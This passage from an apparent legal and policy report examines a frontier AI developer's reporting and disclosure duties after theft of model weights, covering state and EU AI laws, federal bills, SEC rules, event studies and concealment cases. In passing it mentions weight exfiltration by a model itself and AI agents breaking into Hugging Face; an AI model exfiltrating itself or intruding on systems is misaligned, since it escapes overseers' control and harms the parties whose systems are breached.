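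California's SB 53 changed in the same direction. In July 2025, the bill treated any exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident, with no mention of injury, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes that the bill's supporters had since made to address opposition, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

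The analysis does not identify who asked for that change. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The legislature considered a duty to report all thefts of weights and then removed it, so a court would have little reason to read that duty back into the law. SB 53's whistleblower rules use a wider definition that includes property loss, but they protect employees who speak up and do not require the company to report.

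### The European Union

The EU's AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is one if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires companies that offer such a model in the EU, wherever they are based, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

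Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The simple case does not clearly fit any of them. A lawyer could argue that losing exclusive control over an asset worth billions is serious harm to property. But the developer still has its model, and the definition seems meant to cover damage that an AI system causes, not crimes against its owner.

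The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is much clearer. Its safety and security chapter requires a company that has signed the code to send an initial report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself. The deadline is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

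The natural reading of the code is that exfiltration counts as a serious incident by itself, because the code lists it as a separate result alongside death and injury. A signatory might object that the code only explains how to comply with the AI Act, so a breach must still meet the act's definition of a serious incident, but a developer that relied on this objection would be taking a considerable risk.

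After the initial report, signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It is not obvious when a theft of weights is resolved, because the developer can remove the intruder and repair the weakness but can't get the copy back.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant chapter here. Meta refused to sign. A developer that hasn't signed must find another way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and can more easily argue that a theft without harm is not reportable. Unreleased models, which a thief may prefer, are a difficult case whether or not the developer has signed, because the act regulates models that companies place on the EU market.

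These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office would not publish the report, because Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The same article lets the Commission share information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. An American agency could therefore learn of a theft in California from the Commission.

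### Critical infrastructure, defence contracts and personal data

The broadest American duty may eventually come from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA, even if no one is injured, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Reporting under the act is voluntary until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it and moved its target to May 2026, so a developer that discovers a theft should check the rule's status on the first day.

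The proposed CIRCIA rule would probably require a large developer to report the theft of a frontier model's full weights. It would cover most companies that operate in one of sixteen critical infrastructure sectors and are too large to count as small businesses. Information technology is one of those sectors, though AI is not. A substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems would qualify as an incident, and such a theft seems a clear example. The reports are exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act, and CIRCIA limits how regulators and courts can use them against the company that filed them.

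A standard clause in US defence contracts already requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects protected but unclassified defence information, or a company system that handles it. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days so that investigators can examine them. The report goes to the Pentagon, which does not publish it.

Whether this clause covers stolen weights depends on the data used to train the model and the system that stored the weights. The clause would probably apply if the developer had fine-tuned the model on protected military data or stored the weights on a system that handled such data. It would probably not apply if the thief copied a commercial model from a research cluster that held no defence information. Classified systems have separate, stricter rules.

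Privacy laws normally apply only if the thief also took personal data, such as customers' conversations with the model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then requires the company to report the breach to a data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. Every US state requires companies to notify residents when certain personal data is stolen. Since January 2026, California has given companies 30 days to do this. A company that notifies more than 500 California residents must also send a sample of the letter to the state attorney general, whose office publishes it.

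These privacy laws are the most likely to make an incident public, because a company can't expect thousands of customers to keep a letter secret. But the company only has to tell them about the loss of personal data, not the theft of the model. The public could learn of the breach months before anyone outside the company learned that the intruder had come for the model.

In Europe, the weights could themselves count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators must consider how likely it is that someone could extract information about real people from it. If they decided a stolen model was not anonymous, the theft of the weights alone might start the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline.

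A listed developer may also have to tell its investors, under securities law that requires a public filing for some incidents.

### Bills in Congress

No federal law yet requires developers to report stolen weights as such. Several bills would, and they drop the injury condition.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. It would cover theft of model weights and any attempted theft with a credible prospect of success. A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, or less if there were an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The report would have to include whatever the developer knew about the suspected thief, the method of attack and the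 weakness the thief used. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per offence, and each day of delay would count as a separate offence, so a developer that stayed silent for a year could in theory owe $730 million.

In return, Moran's bill offers much stronger protection than the state laws do. The report would be exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. Nobody could use it as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit, and regulators could not base an enforcement action on it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The developer would remain liable for anything others could prove from independent information. The Secretary would still have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing.

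The FRONTIER Act is broader, and reporting is only one part of it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, borrows the states' definition of a critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from the category on model weights. Another LessWrong post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, counts three of the bill's four triggers as requiring no harm. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that an earlier federal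 draft, the Great American AI Act, also left out the states' harm condition.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on incident reporting, but Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), as of December 4 neither the revised bill nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. A developer could then have to report the same theft to the Commerce Department and to several states. All three existing state laws provide for a developer to comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but New York would still require a copy of the report.

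The rivals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. What either would require after a theft is less clear, but their main provisions would still matter indirectly. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. A regulator that had approved a model because of its safeguards would have good reason to ask about a stolen copy without them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would probably hear about a theft even if the company didn't have to report it. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability might not cover a thief's deliberate attack using the stolen model, since the model would be doing what its user intended.

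Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would instead create a channel for confidential reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but would not require developers to use it.

### Should a developer have to report a theft that has hurt nobody?

Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to report a model theft. They wrote days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which they thought the state laws arguably did not cover. In their view, governments need mandatory reports because AI companies know far more about their technology than officials do and may be reluctant to share bad news. A law that requires a report only after mass deaths or enormous damage gives the government little new information, because by then everyone knows. Some conditions in the current laws are also impossible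 to judge without the information that a report is meant to provide. They conclude that, at the very least, model theft and loss of control should be reportable before any harm occurs.

The argument is especially strong for theft. After a factory explosion, the authorities know where to look, but an attack with a stolen model could happen on another continent a year later, with nothing to connect it to the developer. Investigators would probably miss the connection unless they already knew about the theft. SB 53's opening findings call timely reports essential for informing authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and an undetected copy of a frontier model in a criminal's hands is surely such a risk.

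Voluntary reporting also has a weakness in that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say little, as Arnold and Llerena point out. Fifteen attorneys general used OpenAI's own statements about the Hugging Face intrusion to support their demands. A company that saw this happen might decide not to disclose its next incident.

One objection is that the people who would have to write a report in the first days after a theft are also the ones who must find the intruder. Arnold and Llerena answer that the law could require a simple notice at first and a full report once the emergency is over. The existing state laws require little more than a date, an explanation of why the incident qualifies and a short description, which would take an hour or two to write. A badly drafted duty could still be burdensome, because "unauthorised access" to weights might include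 every case of an employee opening the wrong folder. Moran's bill partly addresses this by limiting reports of attempted theft to credible attempts.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Arnold and Llerena propose clear rules to protect companies' information, and suggest that laws could let developers combine reports and remove their names. That works for statistics about minor incidents, but the FBI cannot investigate a theft without knowing which developer was the victim. They also want states to share reports with governors, legislatures, the federal government and close allies, and they criticise state laws that restrict sharing. Sharing makes sense because a state emergency office can do little about a foreign intelligence service, but every extra recipient could leak the news, which might tell the thief that the developer had noticed.

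The reports themselves would also be worth stealing, a danger Arnold and Llerena do not discuss. An office that collected accounts of how intruders had entered each frontier developer would hold something close to a manual for the next theft. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system holding security plans for American chemical plants at CISA, the agency that would receive reports under CIRCIA. CISA found no evidence that they had copied any of the plans.

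This danger depends on what the reports contain. A spy who stole the short notice that California requires would learn that the developer had noticed a theft, which could be useful but would not help anyone break in again. Under Moran's bill, the report would include the method of attack and the weakness that allowed it, and would be due within a week, possibly before the developer had repaired the weakness. A separate provision of Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. If that meant handing over a copy, a thief would have a second place to steal the model from.

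Arnold and Llerena's two-stage report would remove much of this risk, though they proposed it to save time. The first notice could state only which model the thief had copied, when, and whom to contact. The developer could keep the technical details until federal investigators with secure systems asked for them. A duty to report every confirmed theft of frontier weights would then be a small burden on developers and would give the government information it cannot reliably get otherwise. Developers would not have to tell the public, because the report is meant for the few officials who could act on it.

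## What does a listed developer owe its investors, and what do disclosure and concealment cost?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, making the company subject to US disclosure rules for listed companies. Scripps News (2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion and the biggest initial public offering (IPO) on record. A listed company normally has four business days to announce a cybersecurity incident once it decides the incident is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. Anthropic could therefore have to disclose a theft of weights within a week of that decision, even if state AI laws would let it keep the theft secret.

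Studies of share prices suggest that disclosing a theft usually costs a company little, though most of them concern stolen customer data. Concealing a theft may cost nothing if nobody finds out, but if somebody does, investors can sue for hundreds of millions of dollars, and executives who actively hid it can face prosecution.

### Which developers the rule covers

Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, went public before Anthropic, whose offering was larger according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to follow in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named the law firms working on its offering.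 A private developer has no duty to announce incidents to the market, but it can't mislead people who buy its shares, because Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, also covers private sales.

What a listed developer owes its investors after a theft depends on how important the theft is to the company as a whole. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, so its investors might care less about a stolen Gemini model than Anthropic's investors would about a stolen Claude model, since Anthropic sells little else.

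Foreign companies with American listings have a lighter duty. They must give American investors whatever they disclose about a material incident, whether abroad, to a stock exchange or to their shareholders (Lynn, 2023). A Chinese developer listed in New York that announced nothing at home would not have to make a separate announcement under this rule.

### When a theft is material

Companies announce incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for news they must disclose before their next quarterly report. Item 1.05 covers any unauthorised event on systems a company owns or uses that jeopardises the confidentiality of information on them. Theft of a model's weights qualifies, even if the weights were on a cloud provider's machines.

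Whether the theft is material is harder to say. Under the test the US Supreme Court set in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In 1988 the court added that, for events that may or may not happen, a company should weigh how likely the event is and how large it would be. A small chance of a disastrous consequence can therefore make a theft material.

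A developer could argue that losing exclusive possession of its weights changes little for investors. It still has the model and the computers to run it, its customers are unlikely to buy access from a thief, and a better model may replace the stolen one within months. Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Most of that revenue might continue after a theft.

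But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote the rule, expects companies to consider more than the immediate loss of revenue. Damage to a company's reputation or competitive position, or the prospect of lawsuits or government action, can also make an incident material. Government action is a serious possibility for AI developers. According to *The China Clause*, a newsletter's account of Anthropic's prospectus (Zhou, 2026), the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended all customer access until the department lifted them. If a theft led officials to impose such restrictions again, investors would want to know.

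The theft of Anthropic's best current model would therefore probably be material. The theft of a two-year-old model might not be, and the theft of an incomplete copy that the thief could not run would not be. The theft of an unreleased model would probably be material if investors expect that model to produce much of next year's revenue.

The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the incident. A developer that decided on a Thursday would have until the following Wednesday. The rule requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023) cites the SEC's assurance that a company shows good faith by following its normal internal procedures.

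The SEC considers it unreasonable delay to deliberately postpone the meeting at which directors would decide whether an incident is material. It also warned that when an incident affects a company's "crown jewels", the company may know enough to call it material before knowing its full extent. Model weights are an obvious example, so a developer that had confirmed the copying of a complete flagship model would have little reason to put off that decision until it had identified the thief.

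### What the announcement must contain

The company has to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material effect on the business. If some of this is still unknown, the company says so and files an amendment within four business days of finding out.

Item 1.05 requires a listed developer to disclose a material theft publicly, but a few sentences can be enough. The developer might say that an intruder copied the complete weights of one of its models in early March, that it has since removed the intruder, and that it can't yet estimate the effect on its business. It doesn't have to name a suspect. It may also leave out specific or technical information about its systems, its weaknesses and its planned response if that detail would hinder its efforts to contain or repair the damage.

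A company that leaves out technical detail still may not play down the theft. If an intruder took the weights, an announcement that mentioned only "certain research files" would omit the fact investors most needed.

A developer may also want to announce a theft before deciding whether it is material, or after deciding that it isn't. In May 2024, the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance discouraged companies from using Item 1.05 for such announcements, because investors could mistake a minor incident for a material one, according to a law firm's review of the first year of filings (Debevoise, 2025). The developer can instead use Item 8.01, a part of the form for other news. If it later decides that the theft is material, it has four business days to file under Item 1.05 as well.

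### How the government can delay an announcement

The Attorney General can postpone an announcement that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add another 30. In extraordinary circumstances the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for national security. To delay beyond the resulting maximum of 120 days, the company would need a special order from the SEC.

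The theft of a dangerous model would not automatically qualify for a delay, because the Department of Justice (2023) considers the consequences of disclosing the incident by the normal deadline. The developer would have to explain what harm the announcement itself might cause. If terrorists already had the weights, announcing the theft might not make them any more dangerous, and it could help others prepare.

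King & Spalding's *FBI and DOJ Offer Guidance on SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Rules* lists the department's examples of when a delay could be justified. They include an attack that used a technique with no well-known defence, because publicity could lead to more attacks. A delay may also be justified if the intruder reached a system with sensitive government information, or if the company is still repairing critical systems. The government may also have its own reasons for a delay, such as protecting a confidential source or preparing an operation against the attackers. A theft that the government discovered by spying would fit this last category well.

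A company that wants to delay disclosure has little time, because the Attorney General must act within four business days of the company's decision that the incident is material. The company sends its request to the FBI, directly or through another agency such as CISA or the Secret Service, according to the National Law Review. If the Justice Department refuses or does not answer in time, the company must file on the original date. A developer should therefore call the FBI before deciding whether the incident is material. The SEC's staff have confirmed that consulting the Justice Department does not by itself make an incident material.

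Officials expected few incidents to qualify for a delay, and the department has sole discretion, as the law firm Gunderson Dettmer notes. The department can also end a delay early. The company then has four business days to file, according to Mondaq's *Corp Fin issues new CDIs on delaying Form 8-Ks*.

AT&T was the first company known to have used the delay. On April 19, 2024, it learned that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records. The records covered calls and texts by nearly all of its mobile customers over about six months of 2022, but not their content. The Justice Department approved delays on May 9 and June 5, and AT&T announced the theft on July 12, twelve weeks after learning of the claim. The danger to public safety was plain because call records can show whom an FBI agent or an informant has been talking to.

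The network equipment company F5 is a closer match for a developer. In August 2025, it discovered that hackers working for a state had taken some of its main product's source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay in disclosure on September 12, and F5 disclosed the theft on October 15, when it also released software updates. The delay meant that customers could install the fixes on the day they heard the news. A developer would have no such fix to offer for stolen weights. It could ask for time to close the route the thief had used, particularly if other developers had the same weakness, but that reason would no longer apply once they had fixed it.

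Under a separate rule, the company must leave out of its filings any fact about the theft that the government has classified, such as the identity of the agent who reported it. This would not necessarily excuse the company from announcing a theft that it had also found in its own logs.

### Whether the rule will survive

Item 1.05 has had powerful opponents since the SEC adopted it in July 2023. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against it. Peirce argued that it could help criminals and that its exception for law enforcement was too narrow (Anagnosti and Llewellyn, 2025, *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules*). In May 2025, five banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. They complained that a public announcement defeats the purpose of confidential reports to the government, and that ransomware gangs use the rule to pressure victims. In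 November 2023, for example, one gang complained to the SEC that its victim, MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack.

The SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, wants companies to stop disclosing so much information that investors don't need. In January 2026, the agency asked for ideas on how to limit disclosure to material facts, but it had not withdrawn the 2023 rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026). To rescind them, it would have to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that addressed its earlier findings, so a developer would have months of warning.

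Repealing Item 1.05 would also have a limited effect. The theft of a flagship model is a good example of the material information that Atkins says disclosure should focus on. A developer would no longer face the four-day deadline, but it would still have to avoid misleading investors in its quarterly and annual reports, its share sales and its executives' public remarks.

### What Anthropic has told investors about stolen weights

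On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages list risks. Zhou says Anthropic describes model weights in the filing as high-value targets for espionage and theft by states. Anthropic also tells investors that outsiders have tried to copy, distil or reverse-engineer its models, and that copies without its safety controls could raise national security concerns.

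Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model (the first and longest stage of training) by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, EconoTimes reported. A company that accepts such a delay to guard its weights would find it hard to argue later that their theft was unimportant to investors.

These warnings protect Anthropic only while they remain accurate. If it learned that someone had copied its weights, it could no longer tell investors merely that theft was possible. American courts and the SEC have repeatedly treated it as misleading for a company to describe an event as a hypothetical risk when it knew the event had already happened. Anthropic will also have to state in every annual report whether cybersecurity threats, including past incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

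The prospectus is especially risky because, under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company knew it was false. If an intruder had copied a model in the summer of 2026 and Anthropic discovered the theft only in 2027, investors might argue that the prospectus had been misleading from the start. Anthropic could answer that it had warned them about theft in general.

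Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. They could justify announcing a theft for the sake of public safety even if the announcement lowered the share price. But the company's structure gives them no right to withhold news of a material theft.

### How share prices react

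Economists measure the cost of bad news with event studies. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. They then subtract the expected return from the actual one over the days around an announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how much the share's return changes with the market's, and α is the share's average return when the market's return is zero. If a share with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2.8%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the total effect.

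*The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell et al., 2003) examined 43 announcements between 1995 and 2000. When attackers had reached confidential information, the companies' shares lost about 5.5% on average. The other breaches had no significant effect on share prices. The finding looks relevant because stolen weights are confidential information, but only eleven of the 43 cases involved such information, and all are more than 25 years old.

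Kamiya and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, studied a larger and more recent set of attacks, from 2005 to 2017. Shares fell by roughly 1% over three days when attackers took personal financial information such as card numbers, but barely moved after other attacks. The fall was much larger than the attack's direct cost, and they attribute the difference to damage to the company's reputation.

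*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) separates companies that disclosed attacks themselves from those that outsiders exposed, which neither of the other two studies does. Attacks that companies disclosed were associated with a fall of about 0.7% in market value in the month the news came out, compared with about 3.6% for attacks that companies withheld and others later revealed. At Anthropic's opening valuation, these falls would be about $10 billion and $54 billion.

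Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to withhold the most serious attacks, which would have cost more even if disclosed, so the difference isn't simply the cost of dishonesty. Their study also leaves out every attack that remained secret.

Suppose that disclosing an attack costs shareholders 0.7% and that having a concealed attack exposed costs them 3.6%. Concealment is then cheaper for them only if the chance of exposure is below about 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6). If the attack is serious enough to cost 3% even when disclosed, concealment is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below 83%. No study shows which case is closer to the truth for stolen weights.

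Studies of customer data breaches are also a poor guide to the effects of stolen weights. A company that loses card numbers has to notify customers, settle their lawsuits and win back those who leave. Losing weights causes none of that directly, but it may strengthen a competitor or bring in regulators. Trade secret theft is a closer comparison. *The Revictimization of Companies by the Stock Market Who Report Trade Secret Theft Under the Economic Espionage Act* (Carr and Gorman, 2001) found that shares tended to fall when prosecutions revealed that a company had lost trade secrets, but few such prosecutions had taken place by then.

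Item 1.05 filings should eventually provide better evidence, because the rule gives companies less choice about whether to disclose. So far they are few and difficult to compare. In the early months, many companies filed without having decided that the incident was material, a practice the SEC later discouraged. An average over these filings would mix serious thefts with minor ones.

Share price reactions have varied widely from case to case when intruders took code or tools, or tampered with a product. The figures below are simple price changes, not adjusted for movements in the wider market.

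| Company and date | What the intruders did | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| FireEye, December 2020 | Stole the company's hacking tools | Fell 13% the next day, then more than recovered by the end of the month |
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | Hid malicious code in software updates sent to customers | Fell about 25% in two days |
| Microsoft, January 2024 | Read senior staff's emails; Microsoft later reported stolen source code | Barely moved |
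| F5, October 2025 | Stole source code and details of unfixed flaws | Fell more than 10% in a day |

Shares in SolarWinds and F5 fell sharply, and in both cases the theft or tampering put customers' networks at risk. F5 then forecast slower growth, partly because it expected the breach to disrupt sales. Microsoft is so large and diversified that one breach hardly affects its value. FireEye's shares recovered because days later it helped uncover the SolarWinds attack, and investors expected more demand for its services.

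A developer whose weights were stolen would resemble these companies only in part. The thief's copy would not give access to customers' systems, which suggests a smaller fall in share price than F5's. But a company like Anthropic depends on its models far more than Microsoft does on any one product, and investors who thought a theft might bring new export restrictions could sell heavily. The effect on a newly listed company would also be difficult to measure, because economists need several months of ordinary trading to estimate how its shares normally move.

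### The legal cost of disclosing

An honest announcement does not protect a company from lawsuits. If its share price falls, shareholders often sue over what the company had said about its security before the theft. SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle such a case, and F5's shareholders filed one about two months after its announcement.

Shareholders suing under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the statement caused their loss. A theft and a fall in the share price are not enough. Anthropic's admission that its protections are not meant to stop the most determined state attackers would help its defense, because investors could hardly claim it had promised otherwise. A developer that had called its security "industry-leading" would be in a weaker position.

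Lynn notes that a company that files late under Item 1.05 doesn't lose the right to use Form S-3, a short form for selling more shares quickly. Lynn also notes a limited safe harbour, which prevents shareholders from basing a Rule 10b-5 claim on the missed filing alone. The safe harbour ends when the company's next quarterly or annual report is due, and it doesn't cover false statements or prevent the SEC from enforcing the deadline.

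Securities law also affects a limited warning. Regulation FD prohibits a company from giving material information to selected investors before it tells everyone. The rule does not cover most recipients of a warning, such as government agencies and software makers. But Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, as well as competing with it and supplying it with computing power. Anthropic could still warn them privately if they first agreed to keep the information confidential.

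### The legal cost of concealing

Keeping quiet is not always illegal. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that shareholders can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence. They must identify a statement that the silence made misleading, but a large listed company says so much about its security and risks that they can usually find one.

Yahoo is the standard example of late disclosure. Its security staff learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had taken data on hundreds of millions of accounts, and senior managers and lawyers heard about it. Yahoo told investors nothing until September 2016, when it was selling its main business to Verizon. Its annual and quarterly reports in between described data breaches only as a risk. The disclosure lowered Yahoo's market value by about $1.3 billion, or 3%, and after Yahoo revealed a second breach, Verizon cut its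 purchase price by $350 million. In 2018, Yahoo's successor paid $35 million to the SEC and $80 million to settle a shareholder suit.

Alphabet paid far more over a much less serious incident. In March 2018, Google found that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of up to 500,000 users. It had no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Staff warned executives in a memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators, and Google kept quiet until the Wall Street Journal reported the flaw that October. In the meantime, Alphabet's quarterly reports said its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court in California let the shareholders' suit proceed, and Alphabet settled it in 2024 for $350 million. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in that court's territory. A company can therefore pay heavily for hiding an incident that did no proven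 harm, and a theft of weights might also show no proven harm for months.

The SEC's own fines are small by comparison. In October 2024, it settled with four companies that had played down their losses in the SolarWinds attack. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. Unisys had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk although it knew that intruders had taken gigabytes of its data. Mimecast had announced the attack but did not say what kind of source code the hackers had taken. A developer that admitted to a breach without mentioning the stolen weights would be making a similar but larger omission.

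Peirce and Uyeda dissented from those settlements, and the SEC has since become less aggressive. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds itself and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's defences. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the claims about how SolarWinds announced the attack. He kept the claims that a statement on its website overstated its security, but the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. SolarWinds had filed its announcement within two days of learning about the attack, and the judge would not fault it for not knowing everything by then. The ruling should reassure a developer that announces a theft promptly on incomplete evidence.

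Concealment remains legally risky even though the SolarWinds case has ended. Haimavathi Marlier, a former SEC trial lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that a complete failure to disclose a material incident would always be a "bread-and-butter" case for the agency. Shareholders can also sue, regardless of what the SEC decides.

Executives who conceal a breach also risk prosecution. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's head of security, learned in November 2016 that two hackers had copied data on 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony.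 He received three years of probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

Sullivan's case did not make it a crime to stay silent. Misprision requires an active step to hide the felony, and the obstruction charge depended on an investigation already being under way. But stealing trade secrets is a felony, and regulators often question frontier developers. An executive would be in much the same position as Sullivan if they paid a thief to delete the weights and sign a false statement, or altered records before answering the fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026.

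Staff who know about an undisclosed theft also can't sell their shares. A former executive of the credit bureau Equifax went to prison for four months because he sold stock before the public learned of its 2017 breach. A developer might therefore have to stop some or all of its employees from trading, and a sudden ban could start rumours.

### Whether stolen weights remain a trade secret

A developer might fear that announcing a theft would weaken its legal rights over the model. Those rights depend heavily on trade secret law, because copyright may not protect weights, which a computer produces during training. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it.

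Announcing the theft would not destroy this protection, because the public would learn that the weights had been copied but would not see the weights themselves. A private copy in a foreign laboratory would not normally end it either, but publication by the thief might. Courts can still punish the person who stole and published a secret, but they have often refused to stop other people from using information that anyone can download. If a thief posted a model online, as happened to Mistral, the developer could lose most of its practical rights within days, whether or not it had announced the theft.

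The details of an announcement carry some risk because a defendant could use them to argue that the developer had not taken reasonable measures, for example if the developer admitted that hundreds of employees could copy the weights without a second person's approval. Such facts would probably come out in a lawsuit anyway. A defendant could also cite the security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3.

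But "reasonable" does not mean perfect. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant and took pictures that revealed a secret process. A federal appeals court ruled that DuPont had not needed to roof the construction site to guard against aerial spying. A developer that limited access to its weights, monitored transfers and delayed training to improve its defences could make a similar argument about theft by a foreign intelligence service.

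Waiting too long is a greater danger to the developer's rights. The developer has three years to sue from the day it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. It can also ask a court to order a copy seized or prohibit its use, but only after identifying someone within the court's reach. An insider like Linwei Ding is within reach until he leaves the country. In a case like his, the developer gains most by going quickly and confidentially to the FBI, which can arrest the suspect before any announcement warns him.

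## What would a public statement tell the thief and other attackers?

A public statement always tells the thief that someone noticed the theft. It can leave out the details that are usually most sensitive, such as how the defender found out and which weakness the thief used. Revealing the detection matters most while the intruder is still inside the network or the police could still arrest a suspect.

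Nobody has been able to study how thieves react to an announcement about stolen model weights. The best evidence comes from how hacking groups reacted when security companies exposed them, and from research on what happens after someone publishes a software flaw.

### That someone noticed the theft

An intruder who learns they have been detected may hurry to copy whatever else is within reach, destroy evidence or prepare new ways to return. Investigators therefore often stay silent until they have found every route the intruder can use and can close them all at once. If they closed only one, the intruder would learn of the investigation and still have the others.

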